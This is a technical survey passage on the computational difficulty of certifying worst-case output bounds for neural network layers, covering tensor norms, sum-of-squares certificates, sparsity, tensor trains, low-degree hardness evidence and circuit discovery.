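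A 4,096-dimensional space has at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions. Hidden layers often have about four times as many units as inputs, and in those layers the units' weight vectors can't all be orthogonal.

A weaker condition is also enough. The inputs, perhaps after a rotation, must fall into groups such that no output multiplies inputs from different groups. If group b on its own has spectral norm N_b and receives the part x_b of the input, the output length is at most the sum of N_b|x_b|². The squared lengths |x_b|² add up to 1, so the norm of the whole layer is the largest N_b. We can therefore certify the layer by certifying each group separately.

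Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use groups like these for a different kind of guarantee in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*. Their networks are sums of small networks that each read only a few input features. For a given prediction, they look for the smallest set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction however the other features vary within a small region. Finding this set is hard even if every small network reads only a constant number of features. Under standard assumptions, even a program that could solve NP-complete problems instantly would have to solve exponentially many of them to find it.

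The difficulty comes from overlaps. If one small network uses features 1 and 2 and another uses 2 and 3, the choice for feature 2 affects both, and chains of overlaps can connect all the features. When the features split into disjoint groups of bounded size, Refaeli and colleagues need only a linear number of verification calls to a solver, each involving a single group.

They trained networks with such groups on nine tabular datasets. Test accuracy was at most 1.1 percentage points lower than that of networks with a component for every pair of features, and on three datasets it was higher. On HELOC, a credit-risk dataset, the smallest explanations used 21% of the features on average, while a greedy search that removed one feature at a time ended with 55%. These results show that imposing the groups can have little effect on accuracy on small datasets. Because the groups were built into the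 design, the results are not evidence that ordinary training produces them.

### A small subspace of outputs

Low multilinear rank helps because it leaves fewer directions to search. Suppose all of a layer's outputs lie in an r-dimensional subspace. Finding the largest output in any one direction of this subspace is an eigenvalue problem. One can therefore cover the subspace's unit sphere with a grid, so that every direction is within some distance ε of a grid point, and solve one eigenvalue problem per point.

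The grid also gives an upper bound. Suppose the longest output has length N and direction u. That output has component N(u·v) along a nearby grid direction v. Since u and v are unit vectors at most ε apart, u·v is at least 1 − ε²/2. With ε = 0.1, the largest value on the grid is at least 99.5% of N, so dividing it by 0.995 gives a certified upper bound at most about 0.5% too high.

A standard volume argument shows that (1 + 2/ε)^r grid points are enough. The table gives the number of eigenvalue problems for different values of r.

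| Spacing ε | Bound too high by at most | r = 5 | r = 10 | r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 4.1 million | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 0.5 | 14% | 3,125 | 9.8 million | 9.5 × 10¹³ |
| 1 | 100% | 243 | 59,049 | 3.5 × 10⁹ |

A classifier with ten classes has r of at most 10. If each eigenvalue problem takes ten milliseconds, one processor would need a little over a day to bound the length of the classifier's whole vector of scores to within 14%. For r = 20 and the finest spacing, the calculation is infeasible.

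If the layer depends on only a small number s of input directions, the grid can cover those directions instead. Fixing one of the tensor's two input vectors at a grid point leaves a matrix, whose largest singular value is easy to compute. When the inputs split into groups, this method can be applied to each group separately. A layer with 4,096 inputs in 1,024 groups of four needs about 200 million tiny matrix calculations at spacing 0.1, which an ordinary computer can do.

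Low rank also improves the cheap bounds. The unfolding used so far has a row for each output. The unfolding with a row for each input coordinate gives a bound that is at most √r times the spectral norm, because fixing one input vector leaves a matrix of rank at most r. That factor is 3.2 for r = 10 and 4.5 for r = 20, however many inputs the layer has. (For the layer from the first section, this unfolding gives √13, or about 3.61, so the other one happens to be better there.)

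Without low rank, the grid has to be much coarser. *Approximating Tensor Norms via Sphere Covering* (2023) constructs grids of about n³ points in n dimensions and solves a matrix problem at each point. For order-three tensors, this method guarantees a factor of √(n/ln n), up to a constant. With 4,096 inputs and outputs, the factor is about 22, compared with 64 for the unfolding, but the method requires about 7 × 10¹⁰ matrix calculations.

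### Why the cost grows so fast with dimension

Could a better algorithm avoid the exponential growth in r? Evidence against this comes from a similar problem about ReLU networks. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, study networks with one hidden layer that simply add up their units,

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x).

The problem is to compute the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the output per unit of change in the input. For these networks, it equals the length of the longest vector formed by adding up a subset of a₁, …, aₙ.

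For a network of size n with d inputs, known exact methods take time n^O(d), which is polynomial for each fixed d, but the exponent grows with d. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that the problem is W[1]-hard. Under the widely believed assumption that FPT ≠ W[1], this means no exact algorithm runs in time f(d) times a fixed power of n. Known approximation methods reach relative accuracy ε in time (1/ε)^O(d), up to a polynomial factor. Under the same assumption, the proof also rules out any deterministic approximation method in which the power of 1/ε stays fixed as d grows.

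The proof encodes the problem of finding a small pattern inside a large graph. Each choice among m candidates has two inputs of its own, and the weight vectors on those inputs are half the edges of a polygon whose 2m corners lie on a circle. Adding a subset of these edges to a suitable starting point reaches the circle only at a corner, and each corner represents one candidate, so maximising the length of the sum selects a single candidate. The proof uses further inputs to check that the choices fit together. A pattern with k vertices needs 11k + 1 inputs regardless of the graph's size, which affects only the number of hidden units.

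In these networks, each unit reads at most nine inputs, and all the weights are whole numbers. Few inputs and sparse weights therefore don't make the problem easy, unless there are only a handful of inputs. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana also prove sharper limits assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The 3-SAT algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic released in October 2026 refuted that hypothesis, so these limits now need other support. The W[1] results rest on a weaker assumption, which is still open.

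The same theorem applies to one output of a bilinear layer over a box, where every input lies between 0 and 1, if that output's interaction matrix has rank d and no negative eigenvalues. Exact algorithms for this problem take about n^(d−1) steps for n inputs. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, that is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps at rank 5 and 10²⁶ at rank 10. But over a ball, one output is easy to bound at any rank.

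In attention, too, the difficulty of the problem depends on the shape of the input set. The score between two tokens is xᵀMy, where x and y are the tokens' vectors and the rank of M is at most the dimension of the attention head, often 64 or 128. If both vectors range over balls centred on zero, the largest score is the largest singular value of M times the product of the two radii. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) points this out and proves that deciding how large the head's output can get is NP-hard when the two tokens range over boxes. The proof encodes maximum cut in the score, as the proof for one bilinear output over a box did.

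### How inputs are connected

Sparse weights can make sum-of-squares certificates far cheaper, but the saving depends on which inputs interact and not just on how many do. The standard method, which *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022) sets out at length, has three steps:

1. Draw a graph with a vertex for each variable, and join two variables if they appear in the same term of the polynomial or in the same constraint.
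2. Add edges until every cycle of four or more vertices has a shortcut between two vertices that aren't neighbours on the cycle. The result is a chordal extension of the graph.
3. List the maximal cliques of the new graph, and replace the one large semidefinite program with a smaller block for each clique. The blocks must agree where cliques overlap.

*Composition and tensor train structure in polynomial optimization* (2026) explains that the size of a block depends only on the number of variables in its clique. For a quartic polynomial, a clique of ten variables needs a matrix with 66 rows, one for each product of at most two variables. A chordal graph on 4,096 vertices has at most 4,096 maximal cliques. If none has more than ten variables, the whole program is small enough for one machine, whereas the dense version needs a matrix with millions of rows.

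*Global optimization of low-rank polynomials* (2025) notes that at each level of the hierarchy the sparse version's bound is no tighter than the dense version's and may be looser, although it still converges to the true value. *CS-TSSOS* (2020) saves more by combining this method with a second kind of sparsity, the absence of most possible terms.

Two features of bilinear layers can make the graph complete, in which case the method saves nothing. First, the squared length of the output contains the square of each output, which joins every pair of inputs that affect the same output. If each output depends on every input, the graph is complete. Second, the condition that the input has length at most 1 involves every input, so it always joins them all. Adding variables for running totals of the squared inputs avoids this second problem. Each new constraint, tᵢ = tᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ², involves three variables,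 and the cliques grow by only a few variables. Box constraints don't have this problem because each involves a single input.

The size of the cliques depends on how the nonzero weights are arranged as well as how many there are. If the inputs form a chain in which each interacts only with its two neighbours, the cliques have two variables. If 4,096 inputs form a 64-by-64 grid, each has at most four neighbours, but every chordal extension contains a clique of at least 65 variables. In a typical random graph where every vertex has three neighbours, the largest clique of any chordal extension contains a fixed share of the variables. If that share were 10%, the largest block for 4,096 inputs would have over 80,000 rows.

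Finding the chordal extension with the smallest cliques is itself NP-complete in general, according to *Exploiting Sparsity in Complex Polynomial Optimization* (2021). But any chordal extension gives a valid bound, and a poor one only requires more computation.

### Sparse, low-rank outputs can encode graph colouring

A layer can have very simple outputs and still be hard to certify. Hillar and Lim show this with quadratic equations that encode the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a graph can be coloured with three colours so that neighbours always differ.

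The colours are the three complex numbers whose cube is 1. For vertices i and j with colours xᵢ and xⱼ, the expression xᵢ² + xᵢxⱼ + xⱼ² is zero if the colours differ and 3xᵢ² if they are the same. Setting it to zero for every edge therefore forces adjacent vertices to have different colours. Further equations make each xᵢ a cube root of 1, up to a common scale u. Splitting the complex numbers into real and imaginary parts turns the left-hand sides of these equations into real quadratic forms.

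One of Hillar and Lim's examples turns a graph with four vertices and five edges into 35 equations in 35 unknowns. One equation is a sum of 18 squares, added to make the number of equations equal the number of unknowns. Their theorem about eigenvalues needs that equation, but a bound on a norm doesn't, so it can be dropped. Each remaining equation has at most five variables, so its interaction matrix has rank at most five. The system has a nonzero solution exactly when the graph has a proper colouring.

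Majumdar's two-layer construction turns these equations into a norm problem. Deciding whether the network's output can reach a given threshold is therefore NP-hard, even when all the quadratic forms in the equations are sparse and low-rank.

Also requiring each input to appear in few of the equations doesn't help. Three-colouring a graph stays NP-complete when no vertex has more than four neighbours, and in that case each unknown except u appears in at most 13 equations.

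The layer that Hillar and Lim build from cliques shows the same thing for the output length of a single layer. An output for an edge is a single product uᵢuⱼ, so its interaction matrix has two nonzero entries and rank two. Each matrix acts on only two directions, but these differ from edge to edge. If every vertex has an edge, the matrices together act on the whole input space, and the tensor has the largest possible multilinear rank on the input side.

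A low-rank condition has to hold for every weighted combination of outputs. If every combination has rank at most k, the unfolding bound is within a factor of √k of the spectral norm. Pearce and colleagues found that each digit's interaction matrix has only a few important eigenvectors, but that doesn't by itself make the layer easy. If ten outputs each have rank 5, a combination can have rank 50, which makes the factor about 7.

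The colouring equations also become easy when the graph is simple enough. A ring of 4,096 vertices has a chordal extension whose cliques have three vertices, so a program can go around the ring, checking at most 27 colourings per clique. The individual equations look the same as in the hard cases and differ only in how they connect.

### A structured part plus a remainder

Trained weights won't meet any of these conditions exactly, but they may come close. Suppose the weight tensor T is the sum of a structured part S, whose norm one of the methods above can find, and a remainder R. On any input, the output of T is the output of S plus the output of R. Therefore

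norm of T ≤ norm of S + U(R),

where U(R) is any computable upper bound on the norm of the remainder, such as its largest unfolded singular value or its Frobenius norm. The norm of T is also at least the norm of S minus U(R), so a small U(R) proves that the bound is tight.

A small example is the layer y₁ = 3x₁² + x₂², y₂ = 0.1x₁x₂. The first output has norm 3 and the remainder, y₂, has norm 0.05, so the bound is 3.05. The true value is 3. If the coefficient of x₁x₂ is 4, as in the original layer, the same split gives 3 + 2 = 5, which is a looser bound than the Frobenius norm of the whole layer.

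Any split into S and a remainder gives a valid bound, however it was found, so interpretability methods are useful for certification even when nobody can prove anything about the methods themselves. For example, a researcher can get S from a decomposition trained on data, and the proof then depends only on S and the remainder.

How small does the remainder have to be? Suppose that S accounts for 99% of the squared weight. The Frobenius norm of the remainder is then a tenth of the Frobenius norm of T. If S is a single component, its norm is almost the whole of that Frobenius norm, and the bound is only about 10% above the norm of S. If S instead consists of 100 orthogonal components of equal size, its norm is only a tenth of its Frobenius norm. The bound on the remainder is then as large as the norm of S, and the total is twice the norm of S. The share of weight that the structured part explains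 is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the certificate. (A better bound on the remainder would help, but if the remainder looks random, such a bound can be expensive.)

In a deep network, later layers magnify the remainder. Suppose the remainder raises the bound on the first layer's output by 1%, and the norms of all later layers are exact. Each bilinear layer squares the bound on its input, so multiplying norms layer by layer gives a bound that is 2% too high after two layers, 8% too high after four, and too high by a factor of 163 after ten.

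### Many random components

Orthogonal components can't outnumber the inputs, but most hidden layers have more units than inputs. *Decomposing Overcomplete 3rd Order Tensors using Sum-of-Squares Algorithms* (Ge and Ma, 2015) shows that a bound can still be certified when components in random directions far outnumber the inputs.

The tensors correspond to layers in which hidden unit i squares aᵢ·x and adds the result to the output along aᵢ. Each entry of aᵢ is 1/√n or −1/√n at random, where n is the number of inputs. If the number m of units is smaller than n^(3/2) by a large enough logarithmic factor, the spectral norm is very likely close to 1, the value a single unit would give. A sum-of-squares program of degree 12 certifies a bound of 1 + 1/log n in polynomial time. The program never certifies this bound for a tensor whose norm exceeds it.

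The proof starts from the inequality

(Σᵢ (aᵢ·x)³)² ≤ Σᵢ (aᵢ·x)⁴ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (aᵢ·aⱼ)(aᵢ·x)²(aⱼ·x)²

for unit inputs x. The first sum on the right is the fourth power of the length that defines the 2-to-4 norm, and for random vectors it stays close to 1. The second sum contains the interactions between different units. It is small because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal and because the signs of aᵢ·aⱼ vary. Proving this with sums of squares is the hard part.

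It is unclear whether the guarantee applies to a network with 4,096 inputs and a hidden layer four times as wide, because the theorem leaves the logarithmic factor in its limit unspecified. The hidden layer has 16,384 units, a sixteenth of n^(3/2), which is 262,144. Dividing n^(3/2) by log n once gives a limit of about 31,500 units, which the layer satisfies, but dividing by log n twice gives a limit of fewer than 4,000, which it exceeds.

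The program is also much too large to run. At degree 12, its matrix has a row for each product of up to six inputs, which means more than 10¹⁸ rows for 4,096 inputs. For a random layer of this size, the unfolding gives a bound of a little over 3, so in practice one would accept a factor of three instead of solving the program.

Ge and Ma's guarantee still holds if the tensor is a sum of random components plus a remainder whose largest singular value, when unfolded into a matrix, is at most 1/(2 log n), or about 0.06 for 4,096 inputs. This bound also covers a structured part plus a remainder, but here the structured part has no small subspace and no separate groups. It is tractable because the components are independent and none of them dominates.

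Trained units are neither independent nor uniformly random, so it matters how much randomness the proofs need. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) greatly weakens the randomness assumption for layers of squares with no mixing of the outputs. It proves that sum-of-squares can certify moment bounds for every subgaussian distribution, meaning one whose tails in every direction fall off at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. Many researchers had expected some of these distributions to have no such certificates. If the rows of the weight matrix are independent draws from a subgaussian distribution with the same variance in every direction, sum-of-squares is very likely to approximate the matrix's 2-to-4 norm well.

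Checking a few statistics of the weights wouldn't establish the condition. Under the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis, an unproved assumption about graphs, there are distributions whose moments look subgaussian up to any chosen order but whose fourth moments have no good sum-of-squares bound. Nobody has to check the condition before using the bound, because a sum-of-squares program returns a valid bound for any weights. The theorem only predicts when that bound will be tight.

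### Tensor trains

A tensor train is a different kind of structure, which arranges the whole input-output map as a chain. Each input feature takes one of finitely many values, and each value selects a small matrix. The output is the product of the selected matrices, in order. The size of the matrices, called the bond dimension, limits how much information can pass from one part of the chain to the next.

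Averages over all inputs are easy to compute for such a model. If the features are independent, one can replace each feature's matrix with its average and multiply the averages together. This takes only one matrix product per feature, even though the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of features.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) uses this property to compute Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average, over all subsets of the other features, of how much the output changes when the feature joins the subset. With 100 features there are 2⁹⁹ subsets. Marzouk and colleagues show that the weights for the subsets also form a tensor train. If the model and the input distribution are tensor trains, then the table of Shapley values is one too, and they can compute exact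 values in polynomial time. For general tensor networks, whose small arrays can connect in any pattern, the problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

Even with a small bond dimension, a tensor train's exact average can be easy to compute while its exact worst case is hard. For example, suppose the output is (a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ)², where the weights a₁, …, aₙ are whole numbers and each input is 1 or −1. A tensor train with bond dimension 3 can compute this by passing along the number 1, the running total and its square. The average output is the sum of the squared weights. But the smallest output is zero exactly when the weights split into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete.

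This hardness depends on the weights having many digits. With 4,096 weights stored as 8-bit integers, the running total can take only about a million values. A program can find the exact minimum in about four billion steps by tracking which totals are reachable after each input.

If the output is always 0 or 1, the exact average over all inputs does determine the worst case, because an average of zero proves that the model never outputs 1. Marzouk and colleagues provide a way to use this for binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all 1 or −1, by converting them into tensor trains. The conversion takes time proportional to R^W, up to a polynomial factor, where W is the width of the network and R is the largest number of matching inputs that any unit needs in order to switch on. Depth adds only a polynomial factor. With R = 3, the exponential factor is 59,049 for a width of 10,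 about 3.5 billion for a width of 20 and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for a width of 100.

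## Can training produce weights that are still hard to certify?

Training can produce weights that differ from the hard instances people build by hand but still meet none of the conditions that make a bound easy to prove. Part of the weights might look like random noise, or the network might have learned a function that is hard to bound.

### A remainder of pure noise

An n × n × n tensor with n = 512 has 134 million entries. If the entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.01, the tensor's average spectral norm lies between two constant multiples of σ√n, as Boedihardjo (2024) notes in *Injective Norm of Random Tensors with Independent Entries*.

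A standard comparison argument gives a usable constant for bounding the spectral norm of the tensor T, which is the maximum of T(u, x, y) over unit vectors u, x and y. As these vectors change, T(u, x, y) fluctuates no more than σ(g·u + h·x + k·y), where g, h and k are independent vectors of standard normal numbers. The average maximum of T(u, x, y) is therefore at most the average maximum of this simpler quantity, which is σ times the sum of the average lengths of g, h and k. Each length is about √n, so the spectral norm averages at most 3σ√n, or about 0.68. By a concentration inequality that Boedihardjo quotes, the chance that the norm differs from its average by more than 0.05 is below 1 in 100,000.

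The calculation is right for almost every draw, but certifying a particular tensor still requires proof that it isn't an exception. The table shows what the usual methods can prove.

| Quantity | Size | For n = 512 and σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average spectral norm | at most 3σ√n | 0.68 |
| Sum-of-squares bound | σn^(3/4), times constants and logarithms | 1.08 |
| Unfolding | σ(n + √n) | 5.35 |
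| Frobenius norm | σn^(3/2) | 116 |

The n^(3/4) comes from bounding the square of T(u, x, y). Let Tₖ be the slice of the tensor for output k. Then T(u, x, y)² is at most the sum over k of (xᵀTₖy)². This sum depends on x and y only through products of pairs of entries from each vector, so we can write it using a matrix M with a row for each pair (i, i′) and a column for each pair (j, j′). The entry in row (i, i′) and column (j, j′) is the sum over k of Tₖ(i, j)Tₖ(i′, j′).

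The entries of M average zero, except those with i = i′ and j = j′, which average σ²n. Since x and y have length 1, these averages add exactly σ²n to the sum, so one can subtract them from M and account for them separately. If the rest of M behaved like independent random numbers, its largest singular value would be about 2σ²n^(3/2), which would give a bound of about 1.54 on the spectral norm. M has 262,144 rows, but multiplying it by a vector takes 1,024 multiplications of 512-by-512 matrices, so the method is practical at this size. *Strongly Refuting Random CSP without Literals* (2026) describes this general approach, bounding a random tensor through the spectral norms of related matrices, as standard.

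Suppose a trained layer consists of a structured part with norm 5 plus this noise. The true norm is at most about 5.7, while adding the bounds for the two parts gives an upper bound of 6.5 with M, 10.3 with the unfolding and 121 with the Frobenius norm. If the structured part is a single component, the noise holds 99.8% of the squared weight. So a remainder can hold nearly all of a layer's squared weight and still have little effect on the worst case, but the Frobenius bound is too loose to show this.

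The gap between the certifiable bound and the true norm grows with the order of the tensor. *Strongly Refuting Random CSPs Below the Spectral Threshold* (Raghavendra, Rao and Schramm, 2016) reports that known polynomial-time methods certify a bound of about n^(k/4) for order k, although the true norm stays near √n. Ignoring constants, the bound for n = 512 is 4.8 times the true norm at order three and 22.6 times at order four. A single output of two bilinear layers is a tensor of order four.

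But a practical layer can't contain this much independent noise. Making the interaction matrices symmetric lowers the figures in the table by 20 to 30% and leaves about 67 million independent entries. A layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units has only 3.1 million weights, and would need more than 40,000 hidden units to have 67 million. Random weights in a layer of ordinary width therefore produce a much more constrained tensor, which may be easier to certify, like the random components that Ge and Ma studied.

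### Why the gap may be intrinsic

A better certification algorithm for noise could also be used to detect hidden signals. Suppose we add a single component of size 1 along a random direction v to the noise tensor. Feeding v into all three indices now gives a value of about 1, so no valid upper bound can be much below 1. An algorithm that usually returned an upper bound of 0.8 on pure noise could therefore distinguish pure noise from noise with the added component. Raghavendra, Schramm and Steurer (2018) note in *High-dimensional estimation via sum-of-squares proofs* that the same implication holds for every problem in their survey.

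Detecting such a component is a well-studied problem called tensor PCA. An exhaustive search can detect a component somewhat larger than the norm of the noise, which is of order σ√n, but known polynomial-time methods need a component of order σn^(3/4). The claim is about how the gap between these two sizes grows with n. At n = 512 the constants matter as much as the exponents, so a component of size 1 may well be detectable in practice.

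There are three kinds of evidence that no fast algorithm closes this gap. The first is a limit on one particular method, degree-four sum-of-squares. Raghavendra, Rao and Schramm report a proof by Hopkins and colleagues that it cannot certify an upper bound below about n^(3/4) for order-three noise, up to logarithmic factors.

Reductions from other problems also give evidence of hardness. In a random graph where each pair of vertices is joined with probability ½, the largest clique usually has about 2 log₂ n vertices. If someone plants a clique that is larger than this but much smaller than √n, nobody knows how to find it in polynomial time. Brennan and Bresler derived the hardness of tensor PCA from variants of this planted clique problem, and *Efficient reductions from a Gaussian source with applications to statistical-computational tradeoffs* (2025) extends their result to many kinds of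 non-normal noise. The extension is useful here because the bulk of a trained layer need not be exactly normal.

Tang and colleagues also use planted cliques to show that a single output of a bilinear layer can be hard to bound if its inputs must be sparse. They consider the spectral norm of a matrix when only vectors with at most k nonzero entries are allowed. A simple method approximates this norm within a factor of √k. If planted cliques are hard to detect, no polynomial-time method can improve that factor by more than about the square root of a logarithm.

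### What the low-degree evidence is worth

The remaining evidence comes from low-degree tests, which can compute only polynomials of degree D in the tensor's entries. Their advantage is the largest difference, over all such polynomials, between the polynomial's average on tensors with a hidden component and its average on pure noise, measured in standard deviations of the polynomial on noise. For tensor PCA, this advantage stays bounded when the component is too small for the known fast algorithms. *A Smooth Computational Transition in Tensor PCA* (2025) gives a test whose degree nearly matches the lower bound on the degree needed.

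Results about polynomials are evidence about all other algorithms mostly because predictions based on them have been accurate. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (Hsieh, Kane and colleagues, 2026) lists planted cliques, hidden colourings, tensor models and several other problems in which the predictions match the limits of the best known algorithms.

Random linear equations modulo 2 were always an obvious exception to the conjecture. Low-degree polynomials can't distinguish systems that have a solution from those that don't, but Gaussian elimination can, in polynomial time. Gaussian elimination stops working once a small fraction of the equations are wrong, so Hopkins restricted the conjecture to signals that survive a little random noise and don't depend on how the data are labelled. Under those conditions, if polynomials of degree slightly above log n had only a bounded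 advantage, then no polynomial-time test was supposed to succeed.

Even this careful version is false. In *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) found a problem that an algorithm solves in time n^O(log n), even though the advantage is exactly zero up to degree almost n. The polynomial-time version remained open for about a year, until Mao (2026) disproved it in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* with a test that runs in time proportional to the size of the input.

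Mao's example is a random-looking graph in which a hidden algebraic rule decides which vertices to join. Any small set of edges behaves exactly like independent coin flips, so low-degree polynomials cannot detect the rule. To detect it, the test takes a small part of the graph's adjacency matrix, adds rows formed by multiplying existing ones, and computes the rank. For a truly random graph the columns are independent, but the hidden rule makes some of them depend on others. Weak enough noise leaves enough columns unchanged to preserve this dependence. The construction also works for symmetric tensors of any order and, separately, for data hidden in normally distributed noise.

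These counterexamples depend on an elaborate, deliberately hidden code, whereas the hidden object in tensor PCA is one random direction. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives a more natural exception. Robust subspace recovery means finding a low-dimensional subspace that contains an unusually large share of the data points. In the paper's special case, low-degree polynomials fail, but a simple polynomial-time algorithm succeeds and tolerates noise.

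Hsieh and colleagues prove that for noisy strings of bits whose order doesn't matter, a vanishing advantage rules out every test, however long it runs. For matrices, they have so far ruled out only tests that count a pattern of fixed size. Ruling out the usual eigenvalue methods would require covering patterns whose size grows like log n.

A low-degree bound is now best read as evidence about a large family of algorithms, including most of those people use. For random tensors, the bound agrees with the limits on sum-of-squares and with the reductions, and the counterexamples don't affect either of these. The gap between n^(1/2) and n^(3/4) is therefore probably real, though less certain than it looked in 2024.

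### A function that is easy to learn and hard to bound

Weights may also be hard to certify for reasons other than noise. For example, a network could take 512 inputs, each 1 or −1, and count how many of 5,000 equations they satisfy. Each equation fixes the product of three inputs, such as x₁x₇x₉ = −1. The count is a cubic polynomial, which two bilinear layers with sparse weights can compute if the input also includes a constant 1.

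This function is easy to learn from examples. On random inputs, the product of three signs correlates with the count exactly when those signs share an equation. A million examples are enough to test all of the about 22 million possible triples and recover every equation.

If the equations are random, then almost certainly no input satisfies more than 70% of them. (A given input does so with probability below e^(−400), and there are only about e^355 inputs.) Other systems of equations have a hidden input that satisfies 90%. Proving that a network's output, the number of satisfied equations, never exceeds 3,500 therefore means proving that its equations have no such hidden input.

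Raghavendra, Rao and Schramm report that no known efficient algorithm can distinguish the two kinds when there are far fewer than n^(3/2) equations, which is about 11,600 for 512 inputs. Sum-of-squares provably fails in that range at any fixed degree. Their algorithm can prove the bound with fewer equations, but its running time rises smoothly from polynomial to exponential as the number of equations falls towards n. For 512 inputs, a determined effort might succeed, since 5,000 equations is not far below 11,600. For 4,096 inputs, n^(3/2) is about 262,000, while some 40,000 random equations are enough to make the 70% bound true.

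Every network that computes this count has the same maximum, so compressing the network or rewriting its layers doesn't remove the difficulty. Low rank and sparsity help only when they make the function simple. Ordinary learning from examples is enough to produce this kind of hardness, though someone who sets a network's weights deliberately could also exploit it.

The equation counter is a short sum of simple terms, so it has the structure that learnable tasks presumably must have, but this doesn't make it easy to bound. Whether natural data lead networks to learn such functions is an empirical question. Photographs of digits probably don't, but a model that has learned to check timetables or logic puzzles might contain one, because a tight bound on its score for a given puzzle would settle whether the puzzle has a solution.

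### Random weights and learning

*Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (Daniely and Vardi, 2020) gives a result about learning that can look like direct evidence that typical weights are hard to certify. It studies networks with one hidden layer of about (log n)² ReLU units. The hidden layer's weights are drawn at random, for instance from a normal distribution, and the network's output is the sum of the units, clipped to lie between 0 and 1. A learner sees only inputs and their outputs, and must predict new outputs with a mean squared error of at most 0.1.

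They prove that no efficient learner succeeds for most choices of weights and every distribution of inputs. The proof assumes that refuting random K-SAT formulas is hard, where K is the number of options per clause. Specifically, it assumes that for every power n^d there is some K for which no polynomial-time algorithm can tell random formulas with n^d clauses from satisfiable ones. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 don't threaten this assumption, because their running times are far from polynomial.

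A property shared by at least 90% of random weight matrices therefore cannot explain why learning works. Any property of real weights that does explain it must be rare among random weights.

But the learner in this theorem never sees the weights. Anyone who has them can predict every output perfectly by running the network. Certification can be trivial for these networks even though they are hard to learn. Clipping keeps the output from exceeding 1, and long enough inputs reach that value, so 1 is a tight bound. The equation counter is easy to learn but hard to bound, so hardness of learning is a poor guide to hardness of certification.

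Daniely and Vardi's theorem also applies least to trained networks, because learning succeeded for them, at least on the training distribution. The theorem is still a reason not to assume that typical cases are easy.

### Finding circuits when the network is small or shallow

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, tested whether limiting a few features of the network makes it easy to search for circuits, across many versions of the problem. As in their 2024 paper, a circuit has to reproduce the network's output, either for one input (a local circuit) or for all inputs (a global circuit).

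Deciding whether a local circuit of at most a given size exists is NP-complete. The global version is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems that involve deciding whether some candidate solution passes every possible test. Here the candidates are circuits and the tests are inputs. Checking a circuit on all inputs is itself a certification problem, because it means determining whether two networks always agree.

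Both versions are W[1]-hard even when the parameters include the network's depth, the numbers of inputs and outputs, the largest weight and the size of the circuit. So, if FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm can limit the steep growth in running time to those quantities alone.

FPT ≠ W[1] used to follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but it now needs other support. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) finds that translating a clique problem on a k-by-k grid directly into SAT doesn't let the new algorithms solve it faster in general. So there is no sign yet that these algorithms will also overcome W[1]-hardness.

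Adolfi and colleagues also found easy versions of the problem. One is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the network's output for one input and contains at least one neuron whose removal is known to change that output. The search deletes neurons in any fixed order. The full network gives the right output and an empty one doesn't, so at some point a single deletion breaks the behaviour. Binary search over the number of deletions finds such a point in about 14 runs for 10,000 neurons. This is fast, but the circuit may still contain thousands of useless neurons.

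Checking whether an output survives the deletion of any k neurons from a chosen set is hard in general, but a set of 20 neurons has only about a million subsets, so a computer can try them all.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the hard versions easy, but think the evidence available in early 2025 was against it. They point to circuit-finding methods that disagree with one another or return circuits that fail on new inputs. That evidence is weak because those methods usually remove one component at a time, so they tend to find quasi-minimal circuits in any network, easy or hard. Their failures therefore don't show that the smallest circuits in trained networks are hard to find.

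The later work on neurons and parameter decomposition makes trained networks look more orderly, but it doesn't test the hard problem either. For trained networks, the bounded-parameter results mainly show that if finding circuits turns out to be easy, it won't be because the networks are shallow or their weights are small.

### The comparison with satisfiability solvers

NP-completeness is often a bad predictor of practical difficulty, and satisfiability is the standard example. Engineers who check chip designs and software routinely solve formulas with hundreds of thousands or millions of variables. Modern solvers try values for some variables, work out the consequences, and after each contradiction add a clause that rules out the combination that caused it. Industrial formulas tend to have many short chains of consequences and loosely connected modules, which help this method, though no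 theorem fully explains its success.

The October 2026 algorithms do not affect whether training can produce weights that are still hard to certify. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of that kind give no speedup on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. The algorithms also did not remove worst-case hardness. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, consider it plausible that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0.

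Finding a local circuit in a neural network is in NP, so one can translate the problem into satisfiability and give it to a SAT solver, as Adolfi and colleagues suggest. The same is true of reachability in ReLU networks. The global circuit problem has no efficient translation of this kind unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe are different are equal.

But the same solvers do badly on random formulas. When a random 3-SAT formula has slightly too many clauses to be satisfiable, proving it unsatisfiable can be slow even with several hundred variables. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that such formulas need exponentially long proofs in resolution, the proof system that underlies clause learning. Certifying a network requires the same sort of proof, that no input reaches a forbidden output.

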